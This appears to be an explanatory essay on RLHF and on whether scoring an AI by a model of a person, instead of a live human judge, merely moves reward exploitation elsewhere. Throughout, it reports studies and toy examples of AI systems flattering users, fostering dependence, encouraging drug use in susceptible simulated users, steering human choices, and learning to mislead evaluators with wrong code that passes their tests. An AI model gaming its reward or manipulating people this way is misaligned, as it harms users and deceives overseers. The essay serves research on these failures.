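# Whether replacing a manipulable human judge with a model of one only relocates the exploit

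## How a model comes to judge in place of a person

Many AI systems learn from human approval. People choose which of a system's answers they prefer, and training then makes answers of that kind more common. A known weakness of this method is that the system can also gain approval by changing the person who gives it. One proposed remedy replaces the person with a model of the person, a learned or simulated judge that the system cannot reach. Critics reply that such a model has errors of its own and copies human weaknesses along with human taste, so the system will exploit those instead. How the training works matters to this dispute because most of it already places a model between the person and the AI system.

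### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned high rewards. The reward is easy to supply in chess, but nobody can write down a formula that scores the tact of a refusal letter. RLHF instead learns a formula from people's choices.

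*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, describes the process in three steps. Developers start with a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and train a *reward model* on many such picks. The reward model is usually another language model, altered to return a single number for each answer. Finally, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model toward the answers that scored well.

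The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers score equally, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimizing the average of −log P over the recorded pairs. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A score of 7 therefore means that people would probably choose this answer over one that scores 6, not that the answer is good.

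A reward model's score doesn't show why people would choose an answer. They may have picked answers because they were correct or because they sounded confident, and both reasons are combined in the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems game their rewards, treats this loss of detail as the root of the problem. The reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, and training then optimizes for that number.

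The AI system under training is called the *policy*, or agent. A policy is a rule that sets how likely each output is in each situation. Suppose that when a user asks whether to resign from a job, a chatbot responds with careful questions 80% of the time and with a cheerful yes 20% of the time. If training reverses those proportions, the chatbot has a different policy.

*KL divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of each possible output's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. If the chatbot above moves from 80/20 to 70/30, the divergence is about 0.03. If it moves to 20/80, the divergence is about 0.83. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 subtract a multiple of this quantity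 from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from the reference. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answer that people compared. If a policy moves far enough past that region, its true quality falls while its score still rises, an effect called overoptimization.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy doesn't change, but the user receives a different mix of answers than it would give alone, so KL divergence applies here too. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

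### A judge whom the agent can change

A *live judge* is a real person whose approval supplies the reward and whom the agent can affect. The agent has few opportunities to affect a paid annotator who reads two paragraphs and moves on, but many to affect a user who has talked to it for months and whose thumbs-up goes back into training.

Someone might spend their evenings writing job applications with an assistant. In the first week, the assistant offers useful corrections, and the user gives five replies in ten a thumbs-up. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings, and because slightly warmer replies get slightly more thumbs-up, the replies grow warmer. By the third month, the user comes largely for the praise, misses it on evenings without it, and gives eight replies in ten a thumbs-up. The letters are no better than in the first week, and no more employers write back. The three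 extra thumbs-up come from a change in the user. Training on the ratings is enough to cause this, even if the assistant has no plan to change the user.

Evidence from different sources supports most of the steps in this account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict they had had with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or did not. People with the endorsing chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the conflict. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have picked the chatbot that served users worse.

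That was a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom talked every other day to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views. These participants felt increasingly understood by it, and the rise was steeper than among people with a neutral chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't have come from their learning about the participants. In a separate experiment with 391 participants, the affirming chatbot scored higher on emotional support and validation, with no detectable difference in practical advice. When 500 people tried three unlabeled styles of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. The effects over time were modest. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one narrowed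 the gap between people's readiness to seek advice from the AI and from friends or family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

In both studies the researchers made the chatbot flatter people, so neither shows that training would produce flattery by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads to this kind of behavior in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were open to this, it learned to identify them from hints about their character and behaved properly with the rest. But those users were language models scripted to be gullible or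 overdependent from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that training can create the dependence it exploits.

A milder version happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. A small test group of users liked the new version, while some of the company's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". The company followed the users' judgment and released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing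 too much on short-term feedback.

Those testers were almost *held-out judges*, which the rest of the argument relies on. A held-out judge is a real person whom the developers keep out of the agent's reach and whose verdicts never enter the training. The testers fell short because they had to talk to the model to test it. For the job applications, a recruiter who reads the letters but has never interacted with the assistant would qualify. If the user's ratings rise while the recruiter's stay flat, the assistant is getting better at something other than helping the user.

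### Three uses for a model of a person

A *human model* is any learned or simulated stand-in that predicts how a person would judge or respond. Developers and theorists use such models in three ways, each with a different argument for it.

Models that stand in for human judges are most often used to score answers. The reward model is the standard example. Developers use one mostly to save money, because nobody can pay a person to read every answer a policy writes during training. A newer practice also saves on the human comparisons used to train the reward model, by asking a language model which answer is better. According to Lambert, a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers using a written principle,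 and its choices replace human ones. Other developers give the AI judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one request. For a request to suggest five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five artifacts and intriguing descriptions.

A judge trained on AI labels inherits another model's idea of what people value, including its blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias is consistent, so training can push a model in its direction.

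A human model can also act as a *user simulator*, which plays the person's side of a conversation so that the policy can practice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the simulator an aim that the assistant can't see, such as having a text rewritten more concisely, and the two take up to five turns each. Two other language models, which know the aim, then score the conversation from 0 to 10. The simulator and the scorers are separate models, so either could be wrong without the other. Real people took part only afterwards, when 283 of them compared the finished assistants. Simulation is cheap, scales easily and spares people from dealing with half-trained systems, but sparing them does nothing in particular to make the reward more reliable. How well practice with simulated users carries over to real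 ones has to be tested in trials.

The remaining use of a model is to predict what a person would have said without the agent's influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery carries no information about what that person would have written.

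Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) turn this into a design in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent predicts the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, then pursues that reward in the real world. They suggest that the prediction may be a good indication of "what a non-manipulated user wants". In the job seeker's case, the model would have to estimate how the user would rate tonight's reply after three months with a plain assistant that had not been tuned for thumbs-up ratings. That imagined user never came to depend on praise, so the agent gains no reward by making the real user dependent on it.

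An ordinary reward model does not do this automatically. If it is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the third month, it will predict a dependent user's ratings quite accurately. This may hardly matter to a developer who wants cheap scores, because fresh ratings from users keep the model up to date, and an error is tolerable as long as it costs less than the labels would have. A developer who wants protection has to care where the ratings came from and what the agent had already done to the people who gave them. The model's errors also matter more to this developer, who has to accept them in exchange for the protection.

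The first use is widespread in practice. In 2025 OpenAI described training ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and in 2026 Lambert treated AI feedback and rubrics as established methods, though human labels are still used. Researchers are also quickly adopting simulated partners. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments for AI agents, lists simulators that play cooperative, vague and emotional users, and others with lasting personas. It also warns that researchers often use more models to grade the resulting systems, so a reported gain may reflect agreement with the grader more than any benefit to real users. Work on predicting an uninfluenced person is still mostly theoretical, using formal models and small grid-world examples.

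The dispute is about this last use, and about any scorer or simulator adopted for the same protective reason. The critics' position, here called the *relocation claim*, is that replacing the live judge with a human model moves the exploit without reducing the harm. Suppose the job seeker's assistant is now scored by a model of the user as they would have been without the assistant's influence. Making the real user crave praise no longer raises its score. The question is whether training then produces better letters or letters that the model wrongly rates as better, and whether the job seeker is any better off than before in the second case.

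## What the substitution removes and what it leaves

The case for an uninfluenced judge rests on a result about incentives, and the claim that the exploit is only relocated concerns what that result leaves out. Everitt and colleagues derive the result in their paper on reward tampering using *causal influence diagrams*, charts of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's choices, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else that matters.

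### Cutting the path through the judge

In the job seeker's case, a reply can lead to a high rating along two routes:

reply → better letter → rating

reply → changed user → rating

The developer wants the assistant to earn its ratings through the letter, but the assistant can also earn them by influencing the user. An agent can gain by influencing something only if it can affect that thing and the thing can affect its reward. In a diagram, the thing must lie on a route from the agent's choice to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, for single decisions, a diagram permits an incentive to influence something exactly when that thing lies on such a route.

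The diagram can rule out an incentive or permit one, but showing that one exists also requires numbers. A user whom no reply could sway would occupy the same place in the diagram as one who could be swayed. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarizes these results, claims more than a diagram can show when it calls an agent's incentive to modify the people who enforce its limits "formally derived".

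*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he then rates each further showing at +100, so his ratings total zero after two showings. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, a recommender that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. If every step is scored by his original preferences, the recommender does best by not showing him the theories.

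The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose, a *counterfactual reward function*, closes the route through the judge. The judge as they would have been under the fixed, safe policy scores what the agent really does:

reward = R(what really happened; the judge as they would have been)

The agent's real actions do not affect the imagined judge. The paper's worked example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. It changes to reward diamonds if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change its settings by standing on certain tiles. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and delivering both rocks and diamonds. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy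 would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

A developer can get a similar effect with less effort by recording the judge's preferences before the agent starts and never updating them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats this frozen model and the counterfactual one as one family, since both set the judge's state to a value that the agent's choice can't affect. Approval-directed agents rely on a similar idea. As *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* explains, the current human evaluates plans.

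*Agent Incentives* applies the idea to a recommender. If the recommender is rewarded for real clicks, it may gain by changing users' opinions so that they click more. If it is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, changing the real user's opinions does not increase its reward. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, which the paper counts as an advantage because the system will keep delivering content that people want. That is true as long as the predictions are right. Where they are wrong, the same incentive pushes the recommender toward posts that the model overrates, which is the exploit the critics have in mind.

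### What the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions, each of which amounts to an arrow missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails, for example, if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. It fails more easily with a human judge, because the user also acts in the world. A job seeker who has come to depend on the assistant opens it more often and renews the subscription. If the developer's reward counts either of these, the assistant can again gain reward by influencing the user, even though a model now does the rating.

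The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might provoke the user in order to learn from the reaction. Finally, rewards must be *state-based*, meaning that they depend on what happens in the world and not on what the agent's reward function later becomes. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions, and offer them as a checklist.

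Even when all three hold, one incentive remains, which is to find out more about what the uninfluenced judge would have wanted. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates incentives for control from incentives for information. Information benefits the agent only through its own later choices. An assistant seeking information will ask which jobs the user wants, and most people would welcome that, but Everitt and colleagues also mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

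The agent also has to estimate the imagined judge. This requires causal mechanisms that it can learn from data and that work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. Nobody observes this job seeker after three months with a plain assistant. A developer could give the plain assistant to a random tenth of users and see how they rate replies, but that would describe a typical user, and this job seeker's ratings would still be a guess. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't isolate the part of an action's effect that bypasses the person. A simulator can, because a programmer controls both versions of events, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

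As a shortcut, *Agent Incentives* suggests training the click predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone. This keeps the effect of earlier posts out of the prediction. This approach suits a recommender better than an assistant whose value builds up over months of conversation.

The protection can also shut out legitimate changes in the user's preferences. Suppose the job seeker learns from the assistant that employers skim, and starts to prefer shorter letters. The plain assistant would never have taught them this, so the imagined judge still prefers long ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

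### Uninfluenceable and unriggable judges

Preventing the agent from making its judge more lenient on average is not enough if the agent can still influence the judge in other ways. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows why by distinguishing two properties of a process that learns a reward function.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can only reveal which reward function is right, and the environment has already settled the answer. In symbols,

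P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

Here R is a reward function and h is the history of what the agent did and saw. The history affects the result only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

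The paper's running example is a child who chooses one parent to ask whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. Banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the child picks the career by picking the parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the two answers differ, the choice of parent still determines the career.

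An agent can exploit this gap. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap this for a reward when its opponent wins. Each color is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

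A human judge could be open to the same trick. Suppose the job seeker is strict on half of all evenings and lenient on the other half. An assistant that could make the lenient evenings coincide with its worst letters would get more approval without changing the job seeker's average strictness. A developer who tracked only that average would see nothing wrong. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between this paper's framework and that of Everitt and colleagues. In a comment on it, Ryan Carey guessed that, in short, an uninfluenceable process has no effect in any individual case, while an unriggable one has no effect on average.

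Riggable processes do even worse. *Pitfalls* trained simple agents on a grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one setting, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Asking would have fixed its reward function on the stethoscope, which is worth little, so it never asked. It took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual version went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

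A counterfactual judge is uninfluenceable, but its designers have to get it right in advance. According to *Pitfalls*, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent with nothing to gain from changing a person may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues compare a person's preferences to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands any amount of fumbling. Removing the incentive stops the agent from searching for ways to change the person's preferences. This protects the person only if their preferences can also withstand influence that isn't aimed at changing them, a property the paper calls stability.

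Their own simulation lacked this property. Recommenders suggested ten types of article to ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to shift tastes slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people what they already like.

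Carroll and colleagues describe cases in which a person's original preferences reward a system for influencing that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. An assistant scored by his current preferences does best by motivating him to become one, and then by keeping him at it after he has turned against it. Scoring the assistant by the preferences Derek would have developed without it doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. The paper compares eight objectives for such situations and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

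Neither Derek's assistant nor Bob's recommender exploits an error in the model. The model may describe the original person perfectly, but it is unclear whether that person's wishes should prevail. Even a perfect substitution doesn't guarantee that the user stays unchanged, only that the agent can't raise its score by changing its judge.

### Four parts of a score

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the reward that an agent observes, and treat any gap between them as corruption, whether it comes from a broken sensor or a deceived supervisor. The relocation claim needs a finer division, because it is about exchanging one kind of gap for another. For any output, take four numbers:

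- its quality, meaning how much it really serves the person, lasting effects included
- the score that an uninfluenced person would give it
- the score that the live judge gives it
- the score that the human model gives it

*Shared error* is the uninfluenced person's score minus the quality. *Influence error* is the live judge's score minus the uninfluenced person's. *Model-only error* is the model's score minus the uninfluenced person's. Therefore

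score = quality + influence error + shared error + model-only error

The live judge's score has no model-only error. The model's score has no influence error if its training data came from people the agent hadn't already influenced. The equation is true by definition, but people can dispute how large each term is for the outputs that training produces.

Suppose that an agent can give four answers to a request, with these invented values:

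| Answer | Quality | Influence error | Shared error | Model-only error | Live judge's score | Imperfect model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge-changing | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | **8** | 2 | 2 |
| Odd text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | **8** | 1 |

The live judge picks the judge-changing answer. The imperfect model scores that answer only 2, so the substitution has worked as designed, but the model picks the odd text, which is a worse answer. A perfect model of the uninfluenced person picks flattery, because that person would have picked it. None of the three picks the honest answer. An answer drawn at random would have an average quality of 2.75, higher than that of the answer picked by either the live judge or the imperfect model.

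Small changes to the numbers reverse some of these results. The odd text wins only if its model-only error is above 6. If the error is 5, the imperfect model picks flattery, and the user gets an answer of quality 3 instead of the 2 they would get with the live judge. If flattery's shared error is below 2, the perfect model picks the honest answer. The model's error on the odd text also does no harm if the agent never comes up with that text.

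It is sometimes hard to tell whether a reward model's error is also a human one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes reward models that give higher scores for length, bullet points or a confident tone, so a policy can raise its score without improving its answers. If people would also choose a confident wrong answer, they share the model's error. But the error is the model's alone if, for example, it learned from answers of up to 300 words that people prefer longer ones, and then gives its top score to a 3,000-word reply that all of those people would reject.

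A developer can't tell from the score alone which kind of error it contains. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a general version of this in terms of an agent's *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Without any assumptions about where the reward is corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

Outside comparisons can separate the errors. To estimate the influence error, evaluators can have similar job seekers who never used the assistant rate the same letters, then compare their ratings with the live user's. They can estimate the model-only error by comparing the job seekers' ratings with the model's. Neither comparison reveals shared error, because those job seekers have the same weaknesses as the user. Detecting it requires a judge with better information, such as a recruiter, or an outcome such as the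 number of interviews.

### The relocation claim, step by step

With these terms, the critics' argument has five premises:

1. An accurate model of a person keeps the shared error.
2. An inaccurate model adds model-only error.
3. Optimization finds outputs that benefit from both kinds of error.
4. The available defenses leave much of both.
5. The new exploit is no easier to see than the manipulation it replaces.

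The conclusion is the relocation claim: the exploit moves, and the harm is no smaller.

This doesn't follow from the premises, which are only that errors remain and that training finds them. The conclusion also requires that the remaining errors do as much harm as the influence error did. In the table, a perfect model keeps all of the shared error and optimization finds it, yet the user's answer improves from 2 to 3.

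The substitution didn't cause everything that Premise 1 describes. The live judge also overrated flattery, but an answer that changed the judge scored even higher. Removing that option makes flattery the top-scoring answer, which exposes an existing weakness but can look as if the exploit has moved. The only new kind of error is model-only error. The question is whether the harm it does, plus any harm from shared error that is now exposed, is as large as the harm that influence was doing.

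Premise 5 also affects this comparison. If someone checks the winning answers before release and throws out the odd text, the answer the imperfect model rates next highest is flattery, and the user is better off than with the live judge. This check works less well on the judge-changing answer if the person checking is the one it has changed. Dependence on praise also lasts longer than the evening a user wastes on a page of odd text, and it keeps affecting the user's ratings into the next week.

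The relocation claim has two easily confused readings. The weak reading is that some exploit remains after the substitution. The strong reading is that people end up no better off than they were with the live judge. One successful exploit of a human model proves the weak reading but leaves the strong one open, because it doesn't show what the live judge would have rewarded instead.

To refute the weak reading, someone would have to show that no output the agent can produce wins through an undeserved score. In practice, they would have to train against the model as hard as possible and find that real outcomes keep improving as the score rises. Even then, a stronger agent might find an output that this one missed. They would also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on human judgment, and a developer who has one can usually train on it directly, with little need for a human model.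 The weak reading is therefore probably true of almost any useful human model, but it is also true of live judges, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

A direct comparison could refute the strong reading. Developers would train two assistants from the same starting model for the same length of time, one on its users' own ratings and the other on a model of users it hadn't influenced. They would then randomly assign job seekers to the two assistants. After three months, they would count the interviews, ask recruiters to judge the letters, and check how much each group had come to depend on its assistant. If the model-trained assistant did better on these measures, the strong reading would be false for that kind of system. If it did no better, the critics would be right about that system, even if its users had never been manipulated.

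One such trial would settle the matter only for the amount of training it used. Under light optimization, the model-trained assistant may never find the odd text, in which case it does better. Under heavier optimization, it may find the odd text every time, but the assistant trained on the live judge also becomes better at changing its users. The trial would therefore have to cover the range of training that developers use.

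## Accurate models share the weaknesses of the people they copy

The critics' first premise is that an accurate model of a person reproduces the shared error, the undeserved score that even an uninfluenced person would give. This is true by definition for a perfect model. Real models are imperfect, so it takes experiments to find out whether the tricks that work on them also work on people. If they do, an agent can learn to exploit people without interacting with any.

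### Practicing on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this with three simple games. For each game, they fitted a recurrent neural network (a network that keeps a running memory of past events) to the choices people made in ordinary play. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to control it. The adversary played against people only after this training, because training it on people from the start would have been too slow and needed too many games.

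In the first game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares would give a reward. It tries to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't reward only the target. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 484 people. The adversary got this network to choose the target on 76.4% of trials, and got 157 new people to choose it on 70%. A player it couldn't sway would have chosen the target about half the time.

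The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It placed the target's rewards when the player was about to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. In one simulation, the network tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits. The network had learned its habits from people, who turned out to have the same habits.

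The adversary gained 26.4 points over the 50% baseline against the network and 20 against people, so about three-quarters of the effect carried over. The 6.4-point gap could be model-only error, from tactics that worked only on the network. Dezfouli and colleagues mention that it could also arise because the people who supplied the training data came from a different pool than those who faced the adversary. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

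The adversary's tactics depended on what it was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people did so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary built for people did similarly badly against Q-learners, at 55.2%. Both of these cross-tests used simulated players. They suggest that the main result came from the network's resemblance to people, so a more accurate model may not solve the problem. Greater accuracy removes errors that only the model makes, but it also makes the model more useful for learning to exploit the errors people make.

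A competition on the same kind of game supports the same conclusion. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the organizers paired each of 3,521 people with one of the competing algorithms. Some teams based their reward schedules on quantitative models of choice, and others used psychological principles. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that the model-based schedules biased people's choices the most.

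The adversary was much more limited in the second game, in which players press a key when they see a common sign and hold back when they see a rare one. Rare signs make up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose only when they appeared, and it received no information about how the player was doing. After training on a network fitted to 770 people, it raised the average number of errors among new players from 9.5 to 11.7. It put more of the rare signs near the end, when players make more errors, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert.

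In the third game, which is about trust, a player receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can hand some to a partner. The experimenters triple that amount, and the partner returns as much of it as they like. One adversary played the partner and was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once players were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. It took significantly more from 209 people than a partner that acted at random did. Another adversary, trained to even out the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the network.

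People differ in how far they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to individual players' choices in the first two games. A player's behavior before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60. The 36% of players who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options at the start. A judge modeled on the average player would therefore be easier to exploit than some real people and harder than others.

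### From steering choices to winning approval

The adversaries in these games were rewarded for making a player do something. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied a setting closer to the advice people get from real systems. Their participants made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a text was toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation of how much each feature of the case had counted for or against that recommendation.

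For each of four tasks, Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. These networks were crude, predicting between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. Li and Yin then adjusted the numbers in the AI's explanations until the network predicted the decision they wanted, while keeping each explanation supportive of the AI's original recommendation. They wanted unfair decisions, such as people expecting Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to.

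New participants who saw the altered explanations made errors that were more unequal between groups than those who saw standard ones. The difference was statistically significant in three of the tasks and marginally significant in the one on toxic texts. The two sets of participants rated their explanations about equally useful, transparent and trustworthy. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, although asking someone to rate an explanation is a weaker test than asking them to pick out the altered one.

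When Li and Yin used the same method to push people toward decisions that were likely to be correct, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The model had captured how explanations influence people, and whether that helps or harms them depends on what the designer optimizes. A system that optimizes for approval will use this influence wherever it produces approval, even when the answer is wrong.

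*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied training of this kind, in which nobody asked the policy to mislead. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to test it. The policy trained against one of three stand-ins for a human judge. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct.

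| Stand-in for the human judge | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions: reward model trained on verdicts about such answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions: reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

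With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a learned model, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. It matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The trained policy wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. When Wen and colleagues trained the policy on true correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

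In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the results for the reading task. They found in the code that the reward models were never given the passage, so these models could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy was given a version so short that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from it, so it could learn to be persuasive but not correct. When they reran the setting with general chat preferences, using a newer language model and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings.

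*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of this critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They say that they withheld the passage on purpose, because real people with little time can't check long articles either, and that cutting texts short is common outside the largest laboratories. In the same post, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws they found explained most of the effect in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

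The objection weakens the case that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, because a competent developer would let the reward model see the passage. It matters less to the question of whether exploits carry over to people. The evaluators had the passage and still fell for arguments that the policy had optimized against a reward model that couldn't see it. A plausible argument could score well with the reward model because it lacked the passage, and could also convince the evaluators because three minutes wasn't enough time to check the facts.

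### Errors that people and networks only partly share

Experiments on images show that the overlap between a model's weaknesses and people's can also be small. Slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a network confidently call an elephant a clock, while people see an elephant with some noise on it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people. They showed participants two nearly identical versions of a picture, which might contain nothing like a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

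People were about 3 to 7 percentage points more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks would have chosen. In two of the three experiments, the researchers compared pictures altered toward different categories or used a mirrored copy of the same noise, so the effect wasn't a reaction to noise in general. The effect grew with the size of the pixel changes. Networks and people are therefore sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but changes that completely alter a network's answer have only a slight effect on a person's.

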